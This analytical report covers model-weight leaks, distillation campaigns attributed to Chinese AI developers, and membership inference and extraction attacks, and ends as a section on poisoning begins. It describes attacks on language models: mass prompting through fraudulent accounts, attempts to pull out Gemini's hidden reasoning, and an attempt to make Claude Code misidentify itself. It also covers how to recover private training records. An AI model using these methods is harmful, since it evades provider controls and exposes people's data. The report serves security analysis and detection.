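The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the NovelAI case. NovelAI's notice mentioned proprietary software and source code, so the theft of its weights may not count as confirmed. The report also centres on closed models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, whereas NovelAI had adapted an openly available one. The finding looks right for the leading companies' models. According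 to the report, some developers have promised to protect their weights against criminal gangs and insiders, while others have made no public commitment.

Several later leaks and break-ins at AI companies involved material other than model weights. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes how a packaging error led Anthropic to publish 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. The tool calls the model, but its source code doesn't contain the weights. At the music company Suno, a hacker used a worm to get an employee's credentials. According to Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code*, the hacker reached source code and reportedly a list of hundreds of thousands of customers.

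On October 9, 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot reported that OpenAI had seen no sign that anyone accessed model weights.

The other case began as a research project. Cathedral, a security startup, said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet reported that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its bug-bounty rules, which Cathedral disputes, but both accounts describe a demonstration of an ordinary break-in.

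In both cases, the company that owns the weights gave the assurance about them. The leaks at Meta, Mistral and NovelAI became known because somebody posted the files. A thief who wanted to use a model privately would have no reason to post it.

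## Training rival models on a stronger model's outputs

A company that wants its model to match a rival's can distil the rival's model, which means training its own model (the "student") on answers from the rival's (the "teacher"). This doesn't require the rival's weights.

### How distillation works

The developer sends the teacher a set of prompts, often maths problems or programming tasks, collects the answers and throws away the bad ones. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and put together 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, describes the project and is based on more than 300 Chinese papers,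 patents and other documents.

The rest is ordinary fine-tuning. At each point in the teacher's answer, the student receives the prompt and the answer so far, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's actual token more probable. For an answer of n tokens, it tries to reduce this error:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

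Here p₁ is the probability that the student gave to the teacher's first token, and so on. A token that the student gave a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the total, while one at 0.8 adds only 0.22. As the loss falls, the student's answers become more like the teacher's.

A teacher model's written reasoning is often more useful for training a student model than its final answer. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons in writing before it answers, produced about 5,090 words per problem on one set of prompts, of which only 284 were the final answer. A student trained on the full text gets about 18 times as much material, including the steps that led to the answer.

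Distillation can work with very little data, but it doesn't always. Rawat and colleagues trained 24 small models on roughly 1,000 answers each, and set aside five because the training hadn't improved them. One of Google's Gemma models went from 38% to 51% on a test of school maths after training on answers from a larger OpenAI model. A small Qwen model, which started at 67%, never got above 70%, whichever model's answers it trained on.

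### When distillation breaks the rules

Distillation is a standard method, and Google sells tools for it to its cloud customers. Developers also train their models on the outputs of other companies' models. Fortune (2026) reported that the American startup Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to generate some early training data for its Inkling model.

A company that distils another company's model without permission may break several rules of differing seriousness. It may breach the provider's terms of service. OpenAI restricts using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids training competing systems without its permission. The company may also open accounts under false details or evade a regional limit. Anthropic doesn't sell commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries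 elsewhere, so a Chinese developer that wants a lot of Claude's answers has to hide its identity.

Distillation is not illegal in itself, according to Reuters, though US officials warned Chinese regulators at talks in Chengdu in July 2026 that some collection of model outputs could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments. Representative Mike Lawler has proposed a bill to extend export controls to technology that foreign companies reach through the cloud, to close what he told Fortune (2026) is a loophole in current law.

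Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, objects to the phrase "distillation attack". According to a summary in bayesiansapien's *The Distillation Panic* (2026), he thinks the phrase confuses a training method that every lab uses with abuses such as false identities and tricks for extracting hidden reasoning. His objection to the wording seems right, since the misconduct lies in how the developer got the answers.

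### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disclosed

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI and Google both reported attempts to copy their models. In a memo to the US House select committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defences (Bloomberg, in Taipei Times, 2026). The company had begun raising the issue privately shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen suspicious activity from accounts associated with DeepSeek employees, and that it suspected other Chinese developers and university laboratories.

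Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes frequent attempts of this kind during 2025. It attributes them to private companies and researchers around the world but names none of them. In one campaign, somebody sent more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Google's Gemini model reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally summarises before users see it. The range of questions suggested that the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning. If so, the sender collected many ordinary answers but not the full reasoning, which was the most valuable part.

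On February 23, Anthropic gave far more detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed each campaign to a company "with high confidence", using IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The table lists each campaign, with shares calculated from Anthropic's minimum figures.

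| Company | Exchanges | Share | What it was after | Grounds for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 0.9% | Reasoning, marking of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions | Coordinated timing, shared payment methods, metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 20.5% | Reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
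| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 78.5% | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges, while DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1%. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

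The 16 million exchanges average about 670 per account across 24,000 accounts, but Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so its average must have been above 3,400. Other accounts belonged to resellers, who buy access to American models and sell it to customers in China. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the distillation queries with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic doesn't explain how it separated the two when it counted the exchanges.

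These exchanges would have cost far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars that leading developers spend to create a model. If each exchange returned 1,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the total would be 16 billion tokens. Even at $50 per million tokens, Fortune's figure for Claude Fable in July 2026, that would cost $800,000.

These totals don't measure how much the student models gained. An exchange might be one line or a long program, and nobody outside the three companies knows how many answers they kept. The companies also used Claude differently. DeepSeek had it score answers against a set of criteria, and developers can use such scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are also 30 times the number of answers that the Shanghai researchers took from o1. DeepSeek may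 have gained nothing from its 1% of the exchanges, or it may have gained more than MiniMax did from its 79%.

In June Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to two US senators. According to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026), the letter described 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5, or about 640,000 exchanges a day and 26 per account per day. Anthropic blamed "operators affiliated with" Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory, a looser connection than tracing accounts to a company's own researchers.

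### The American agencies' advisory

In April 2026 the White House accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax in a joint advisory, along with two more Chinese developers, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said distillation campaigns "form the core" of the companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported.

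SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that, according to the agencies, the companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies also said that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model and that Z.AI collected reasoning from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They said that StepFun shared premium subscriptions among pools of employee accounts, and that MiniMax tried to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product.

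The advisory is useful, but it does not independently verify everything the companies had claimed. It includes MiniMax's 24-hour switch and the huge networks of fraudulent accounts, and the agencies cite industry disclosures for the networks. The agencies also say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld points out that this is an inference and that the agencies present no direct evidence for it.

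SecureWorld reports that DeepSeek's campaign helped train its V3 and R1 models, and that it targeted models including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, before Claude 3.7 or GPT-5 came out. Of the models listed, only some older GPT-4 models could have helped train the original V3 and R1. DeepSeek released updated versions of both during 2025, so the agencies may mean those. If they do, the advisory is weaker evidence than it first appears about the original R1, which alarmed American developers in January 2025.

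### How China and the companies have replied

The Chinese embassy called the White House's April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. After American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce gave a longer reply in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and any legal basis, and applied a double standard because many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

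The companies themselves have said much less. Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's letter. It also did not respond in November, when Reuters asked about research papers in which Alibaba staff described training on OpenAI's outputs.

The ministry's one testable argument was that Chinese models had come out too soon after the American ones for distillation to explain them. Moonshot released K3 on July 16, 2026, when Claude Fable 5 was still very new. Anthropic had also disabled access to Fable 5 worldwide after the US government restricted it on June 12. Moonshot therefore can't have had long to collect Fable 5's answers, and K3 is unlikely to be mainly a copy of it.

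But developers usually add this kind of training data late, after the months of training that give a model most of its knowledge, and a few weeks could be enough for that later step. The timing therefore makes the strongest version of the accusation less plausible, but it is consistent with the weaker version, that Moonshot used some of Fable's answers to improve a model it had already largely built.

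### Evidence that the queries took place

The model providers hold the logs, and none has published any. Anthropic ended its February post by saying it wanted "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". The post contains totals, descriptions and one approximate example of a prompt, but outsiders can't use these to check the totals.

The traffic could also have an innocent explanation. Engineers at a Chinese AI company may use Claude to write code, as engineers elsewhere do, and a company that benchmarks rivals' models sends them thousands of similar questions. Anthropic says it saw variations of the same prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill. That would be strange behaviour for ordinary programmers, but a large benchmarking operation might look more like it, and SecureWorld warns that automated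 checks can mistake benchmarking for distillation.

The best outside evidence comes from Chinese researchers, who have openly published accounts of training on American models' outputs and had no obvious reason to invent them. Besides the Shanghai project, Reuters found a paper from April 2025 in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. In an earlier review of more than 80 papers and patents, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), Reuters found that military researchers had trained systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

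The papers show that people in China collect American models' answers for training, and three competing American companies say they have seen this on their own systems. I'd be surprised if all three were wrong about that, so I grade the campaigns as observed attempts. The exact totals, such as Anthropic's 16 million exchanges, are the companies' own claims, which the papers don't verify. The papers also don't show that anyone used a false account.

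### Evidence about who sent them

Identifying who sent the queries is harder, particularly when the traffic goes through resellers whose business is to hide their customers. The evidence against DeepSeek is the broadest, since OpenAI, Anthropic and the three agencies all accuse it, and both companies say they traced accounts to its staff. The public case against StepFun and Z.AI consists of the agencies' advisory. Alibaba's researchers have in effect admitted to using OpenAI's outputs, but that doesn't show who ran the 25,000 accounts that queried Claude in 2026.

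Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, so some outsiders have seen part of the evidence. It says industry partners confirmed some of its findings, but most of these partners also have an interest in stopping distillation. A lawsuit would let the accused companies examine and challenge the logs, but Anthropic had announced none when *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covered the disclosure.

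Anthropic also used its findings politically, arguing in the same post that they strengthened the case for limiting China's access to advanced chips. Many online commentators dismissed the complaint because Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over the books it used for training. The settlement may be a good reason not to feel sorry for the company, but it has no bearing on who sent the queries.

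The attributions are plausible, and Anthropic gives details specific enough that errors would be embarrassing. But the accusers are interested parties, and we have only their word that the named companies made these attempts.

### Finding the teacher in a released model

Moonshot, DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so outsiders can look for signs that a model was trained on another's outputs without seeing any logs. The crudest method is to ask the model what it is. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, the model sometimes identified itself as Alibaba's Qwen when asked in Chinese. Gjorgjievski (2026), in *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?*, concluded that Anthropic probably hadn't distilled Qwen, and listed stray text in the training data among the possible causes. Chatbots' answers are now common on the web, so any new model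 can pick up another's name by accident, and a Chinese model calling itself Claude is equally weak evidence that it was trained on Claude's outputs.

Rawat and colleagues developed a much better test. They take the suspect model and an earlier version of it, and measure how well each predicts the answers of several possible teachers. Each candidate's score is the fall in loss between the two versions:

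score = loss of earlier version − loss of suspect

Suppose the loss on teacher A's answers falls from 1.5 to 1.1, while the loss on teacher B's falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The suspect model still predicts B's answers better, perhaps because B writes in a simple style. But A's score, the drop in loss, is 0.4 and B's is only 0.1, so A is more likely to be the teacher.

When the researchers already knew that the real teacher was among ten candidates, the method correctly identified it for all seven publicly released models they tested, each of which had learned from DeepSeek-R1. The signal appeared after a student had trained on only 32 of a teacher's answers.

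It is harder for an investigator to tell whether the model had any of these teachers at all. Rawat and colleagues call a model distilled if the best candidate beats the runner-up by more than a set margin. When they chose the margin using their own students and applied it to the seven released models, they were right in 15 of 28 tests, barely better than chance. Choosing it using other students of the same teacher raised this to 26 of 28. For a teacher they had left out when setting the margin, they were right in 46 of 76 tests, and in five of 19 tests they named a model that wasn't the teacher.

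The method works even less well when the teacher's reasoning is hidden. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, they identified the right teacher in none of the seven cases. The method is therefore weakest in the cases where people most want to use it, because most of the American models in these disputes show outsiders only a summary of their reasoning or none at all.

The researchers tried the method on some disputed models anyway. OpenAI's o1 and an early Qwen reasoning model ranked among the likeliest teachers of DeepSeek-R1, which also favored certain unusual characters that o1 tends to use. This evidence is suggestive and comes from people outside OpenAI's security team, though one of them works at OpenAI and the company helped fund the work. They call the result preliminary. When they tested OpenAI's own open model, GPT-OSS, the likeliest teachers were DeepSeek-R1 and the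 Qwen model. They had no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS to compare it with, and they put little weight on that finding. The R1 result calls for similar caution, since R1's comparison model was also much older and smaller.

Providers could make this kind of training easier to detect by watermarking their models' answers. A watermark is a slight statistical bias in which tokens a model chooses, too faint for a reader to notice. In experiments for *TextSeal* (2026), models trained on watermarked answers picked up the bias with all three watermarks tested. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes a way to detect such a mark by querying the suspected model, without access to its weights. Rewriting the answers before training on them weakens the evidence, as does further training afterwards. Watermarking also doesn't help with answers that a provider has already sent out unmarked.

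In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) detect distilled models without using watermarks. They train two sets of comparison models, one with the teacher's reasoning and one without, and check which set the suspect model resembles. They detected every distilled model while accepting a 2% risk of a false accusation, but they tested only one teacher and one kind of student.

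Anthropic is in a better position than any of these researchers. It should know exactly what Claude generated for the suspicious accounts, including the reasoning hidden from them, and it can download the weights of Kimi and other open models. It could test whether those models assign suspiciously high probability to Claude's actual answers. No provider appears to have published such a test.

### Whether the students improved

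Even a perfect test would show only that a model had trained on Claude's answers, not that the training had improved it. Training didn't improve five of Rawat and colleagues' student models. *TextSeal* reports that its student models improved by 10 to 15 percentage points on school maths, after all the problems that the student could already solve were removed. These are laboratory results with small models that had a lot left to learn. A company whose model is already close to the best might gain much less from another model's answers, or it might gain the particular skill its model lacked.

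An American official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American models. Anthropic says the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on what they took from American models, but gives no measurement. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was one of several factors, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

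Kimi K3's performance gives some support to the second view. When Moonshot released K3, it topped a major coding leaderboard run by Arena, a company that compares models, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that this challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. The ranking is evidence against the claim that K3 only imitates Fable, because a model trained only to imitate another would rarely outperform it. But a developer can distil first and then improve the model by other means, so a high score doesn't show how much distillation contributed.

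Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has suggested that distilled models' abilities may not last as American companies get better at blocking distillation. If these companies stopped the campaigns and Chinese models then fell behind, that would be decent evidence that the models had relied on distillation, although tighter limits on chips could produce the same result.

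Nobody has publicly shown that any of the six companies' main models improved because of the queries, so none of these cases is a confirmed incident yet. The direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with the American models' answers and once without, and compare the two. Only the accused companies have the data to do that, and a company that benefited a lot would have little reason to publish the result.

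## Inferring whether a record was in the training data

Anthropic would have to use a form of membership inference to find out whether Moonshot had trained Kimi on a particular set of Claude's answers. Researchers first studied this attack as a threat to privacy, and the earliest versions targeted medical datasets.

### Estimating how the model would behave without the record

The simplest version of the attack treats a low loss as a sign of membership, but some records have a low loss even on models that weren't trained on them. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tried this attack on an image classifier they had trained on half of a standard set of small photographs. The attack should be most reliable for the 1% of images with the lowest loss, but only 48% of those were members, which is no better than chance. The 1% with the highest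 loss were all non-members, so a high loss was good evidence that an image wasn't in the training data.

A better attack compares the model's score on a record with the score it would probably have given if the record had been left out. The attacker can't rerun the target's training, but can train many imitations of the target, called shadow models, half of them with the record and half without it. Carlini and colleagues built their Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, on this comparison:

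Λ = p(s | record included) / p(s | record left out)

Here s is the target's score on the record, and each p is the probability density of that score among one group of shadow models. For a classifier, s = ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. On this scale, each group's scores roughly follow a bell curve, so the attacker only needs each group's average and spread to estimate the densities.

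Suppose a hospital's model predicts diagnoses, and an attacker has the records of two patients. The first patient is unusual. Shadow models score her record 2 on average without training on it and 4 after training on it. The second patient is a routine case, with averages of 5 and 5.2. The standard deviation is 1 in every group. The hospital's model scores the first record 4.5 and the second 5.5, so it is 98.9% confident about the first patient and 99.6% confident about the second. The first patient's score is about 20 times as likely if her record was in the training data as if it wasn't, while the second patient's score is only 1.08 times as likely. The attacker therefore has good evidence that the first record was in the training data and almost none about the second. An attacker who looked only at the loss would pick the second patient, because the model is more confident about that record.

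If the attacker knew both distributions exactly, no other test based on the score could identify more members at the same rate of false alarms. In practice the attacker has to estimate them. Carlini and colleagues did so with up to 256 shadow models, which was practical because each was a small image classifier that took only six minutes to train.

### Why false positives matter most

Two rates describe how well such an attack works. The true-positive rate is the share of members it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. An attacker can catch more members by loosening the threshold for flagging a record, but this also tends to flag more non-members.

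Many early papers reported accuracy, which can hide whether an attack violates anyone's privacy. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first violates anyone's privacy. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

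Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if members are rare. If π is the share of candidates that really are members, the probability that a flagged record is a member is:

precision = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

Suppose an attack has a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If half of 2,000 candidates are members, the attack flags 50 of the 1,000 members and one of the 1,000 non-members, so a flagged record has about a 98% chance of being a member. If only one candidate in 1,000 is a member, a million candidates include 1,000 members and 999,000 non-members. The attack then flags 50 members and 999 non-members, and the chance falls to about 5%.

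An employer who already suspects that a certain person took part in a study might reasonably act on a flag from the attack, but someone who ran the same attack on a whole city's records would be wrong about 95% of the people it flagged.

### Early results

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, introduced shadow models and used them to attack models built by commercial services. Google and Amazon let customers upload data and receive a model they could query but not inspect. On models of shoppers' purchases, each trained on 10,000 records, the attack had a median accuracy of 94% at Google and 74% at Amazon. It was also more than 70% accurate on a model of hospital stays in Texas. The researchers had chosen the training data and ordered the models themselves, so they exposed nobody.

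Carlini and colleagues later compared this attack with their own on two image classifiers, one with 10 categories and one with 100. The two attacks had fairly similar accuracy but very different true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Attack | Accuracy, 10 categories | Accuracy, 100 categories | Members found at 0.1% false positives, 10 categories | Members found at 0.1% false positives, 100 categories |
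|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 78.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 74.5% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 82.6% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

LiRA's results here look alarming partly because the classifiers had learned their training images perfectly but misclassified 10% and 40% of new ones. That gap makes members easier to identify. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that ordinary measures against this kind of overfitting removed much of LiRA's advantage without making the models less useful. It also found that when a realistic share of the tested records were members, LiRA's precision fell from nearly perfect to much lower.

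### Tests on language models

A large language model is a difficult target because it is usually trained on each text only once or a few times, among billions of others. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five attacks on the Pythia models, whose training data are public. They measured success by AUC, the chance that an attack gives a random text from the training data a higher score than a random text from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the largest model, with 12 billion weights, the best attack reached 0.558 across the whole collection of texts. Computer code was the only kind of text on which any attack exceeded 0.6.

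Part of the difficulty is that "member" is hard to define for text. Duan and colleagues found that, on average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia article held back from training also appeared in the training data. For code the figure was 76.9%. They also replaced a single word or word fragment in texts that had been in the training data, and the attacks nearly always classified the altered texts as non-members. That is technically correct, but if such a text contained someone's medical history, nearly all of it would still have been in the training data.

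Some earlier studies had reported much better results, partly because they measured other differences between members and non-members. The WikiMIA benchmark, for example, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. Articles from 2023 use new names and terms, so one can often tell the groups apart without querying the model under attack. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed this in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* with a classifier that only counted words. It identified 94.7% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5%, far more than the best published attack on that benchmark. Duan and colleagues deliberately produced the same effect by replacing their Wikipedia non-members with articles from August 2023 onwards. The AUC of one attack rose from 0.579 to 0.796, although the model and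 the attack hadn't changed.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using a copy of each Pythia model saved partway through training. Texts the model had been trained on shortly before that point served as members, and texts it was trained on afterwards served as non-members. Because developers shuffle the training data, the two groups do not differ in kind. Classifiers with no access to the model then did no better than chance at telling them apart. The six published attacks tested on models of up to 2.8 billion weights also did no better than chance, measured by AUC.

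These attacks may simply have been weak, since none used shadow models trained for the purpose. To test this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 language models of up to a billion weights and ran LiRA with 128 of them per attack. Under normal training conditions, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, depending on the model. It reached 0.797 when they trained a model on the same data ten times. Language models therefore do reveal some information about which records were in their training data, and the weaker attacks miss most of it. But an outsider using this method on a leading company's model would have to train 128 models like it, and developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one.

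### A nearly perfect comparison

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on single documents. The researchers used OLMo 2 1B, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the training data and their exact order. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and chose one from each pair at random. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training with the chosen documents inserted. The official model, trained on the same data except for the portions that were replaced, gave them a better baseline for results without the documents than any real attacker would have.

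A single exposure to a new document raised the probability that the model gave to each token in it by about 2.2% on average, compared with the document's partner. The effect was clear when averaged over thousands of pairs, but it varied too much between documents for the attack to identify many of them. The AUC was 0.767, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the attack found only 3.8% of members. At that threshold, more than 99% of the flagged documents would be false alarms if one candidate in 500 were a member, and about one in five would be false alarms even if half the candidates were members.

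Some documents were much easier to identify than others. With a separate threshold for each type of document, the attack found 52% of short posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. It found papers more often when the researchers had inserted them repeatedly, identifying about 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times, although each figure rests on only about 100 pairs.

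Fine-tuning is probably a bigger privacy risk than the original training. A hospital might download a public model and fine-tune it on a few thousand patient records, and an attacker can download the same public model to compare with the hospital's version. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) tested this comparison on two language models that work by filling in missing words, and reached average AUCs of 0.902 and 0.942, compared with 0.609 and 0.638 without the original models. These are laboratory results, and the attacker needs the fine-tuned model's probabilities as well as its text, but they suggest that the hospital shouldn't be reassured by how poorly attacks do on pre-training data.

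### Extracting the text itself

An attacker must already have a record to use membership inference, and learns at most whether it was in the training data. Extraction recovers training text from the model. Researchers often test for extraction by giving a model the first 50 tokens of a training document and checking how likely it is to continue with the next 50.

A text that is easy to identify as training data can still be hard to extract from the model. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the training data of one of their models. Of these, 713 were in it, but the researchers couldn't extract any of them with meaningful probability. An attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest one.

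Extraction can still work very well on texts that a model has memorised, and membership inference helps with it. In a case MITRE described in 2024, researchers recovered more than 10,000 training examples from ChatGPT for $200 in query fees, and some contained personal information. Chatbots also invent plausible text, so the researchers used membership inference to separate the real examples from the invented ones. This was a demonstration on a live product, and its results were much more damaging than yes-or-no answers about records the researchers already had.

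### MITRE's advice and its rating

In September 2024, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which studies attacks together with companies, cited the ChatGPT case and warned, "Organizations need to prepare for membership inference attacks." In the July 2026 release of ATLAS, MITRE still rated the technique Feasible, its lowest label.

The two aren't strictly contradictory, because the center gave no date and advice to prepare is not a prediction. The label may also be one level too low. Shokri and colleagues ran their attack through Google's and Amazon's real services, and the ChatGPT researchers used membership inference on the output of a real product, so either case could arguably support a rating of Demonstrated. MITRE gives that rating to a related technique, LLM Data Leakage, which covers getting a language model to reveal private information from its training data, from connected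 documents or from other users.

Neither case would justify the top rating, Realized. There appears to be no public case of anyone using membership inference maliciously against a live system, and none of the 18 incidents in ATLAS involves it. Such an attack could easily go unnoticed, but criminals also have good reasons not to attempt one. A thief who has a patient's full record usually has something more valuable than the fact that a model trained on it. Commercial providers that show probabilities generally show them only for text that the model generates, so a customer can't easily measure the model's loss on their own text. Even if they could, the result would probably be unreliable for a text that appeared only once in the training data.

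The advice to prepare for these attacks was reasonable for organisations that fine-tune models on sensitive records, especially if they publish the weights, but it looks premature for most others. Preparing need not take much work, since *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* found that standard measures against overfitting gave strong protection.

### Evidence in copyright disputes

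Authors and publishers who want to prove that a developer trained on their work have the clearest use for membership inference. They aren't attackers in any ordinary sense, but they need the same test to work well enough to convince a court.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that these tests can't provide such proof. If a test flags a novelist's book as training data, she would still have to show how often it flags books that the developer did not use. That requires versions of the model trained without her novel, which nobody outside the company can produce. She could try the test on other novels instead, but she doesn't know which of those were in the training data. Novels published after the model's release certainly weren't, but the test might flag them less often just because they are newer.

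A defendant could also challenge the test itself. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, imagine an investigator who presents membership inference results to a judge. They found that these attacks often flag records that merely resemble one in the training data, so the accused company could run the test on similar records and show the court the false positives.

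The OLMo experiment suggests this problem could be serious. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues had not inserted into the training data still became about 4.3% more probable per token, because the model had trained on other papers of the same kind. Inserting a paper added only about another 2.3%. Similarly, a model trained on hundreds of crime novels may get better at predicting one it has never seen.

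A publisher with many works has a much stronger case than a single author. With matched pairs and the nearly perfect comparison model, Banaei and colleagues needed 13 pairs to detect training 80% of the time, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. With an earlier public version of the model as the comparison, they needed 87. But the publisher must find documents of the same kind that were definitely not in the training data, and adding more documents doesn't fix a bad match. When the researchers compared StackExchange posts with groups of 13 papers that weren't in the training data, the test wrongly flagged the papers more than 99.9% of the time.

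Zhang and colleagues accept three other kinds of proof. Before publishing a work, an owner can add a "canary", a distinctive string included only for this test. If she picks the string at random from 1,000 candidates and keeps the other 999 secret, a model that wasn't trained on it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking it first, so she knows the false-positive rate. Watermarked text allows a similar calculation. Both methods work only if the owner acted before the developer collected the data, which rules them out for most existing books.

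The third kind of proof is extraction, which works on old texts too. A model is very unlikely to produce several hundred words of a particular article by chance. The New York Times's 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft set passages generated by GPT-4 beside the matching articles. Such a match is strong evidence that the text was in the training data, though it doesn't show where the developer got it, since other websites may have copied the article.

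Failure to extract a text is weak evidence that the developer didn't use it. Hayes and colleagues couldn't extract any of the 713 members that LiRA ranked highest, though they had trained their model on all of them. An author who can't extract their text would do better to ask the court to order the developer to disclose its training data.

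## Poisoning systems that learn from their users, and sabotage by insiders

To poison a model, an attacker must get altered data into its training set, which is usually the main difficulty. A system that retrains on its users' reports or uploads removes that difficulty because it accepts training data from strangers. The attacker also finds out sooner whether the attack worked. Someone who plants text on a website may wait months for a developer to collect it and train on it, but if a spam filter retrains every night, a spammer can see the result the next morning.

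### A filter that learns from reports

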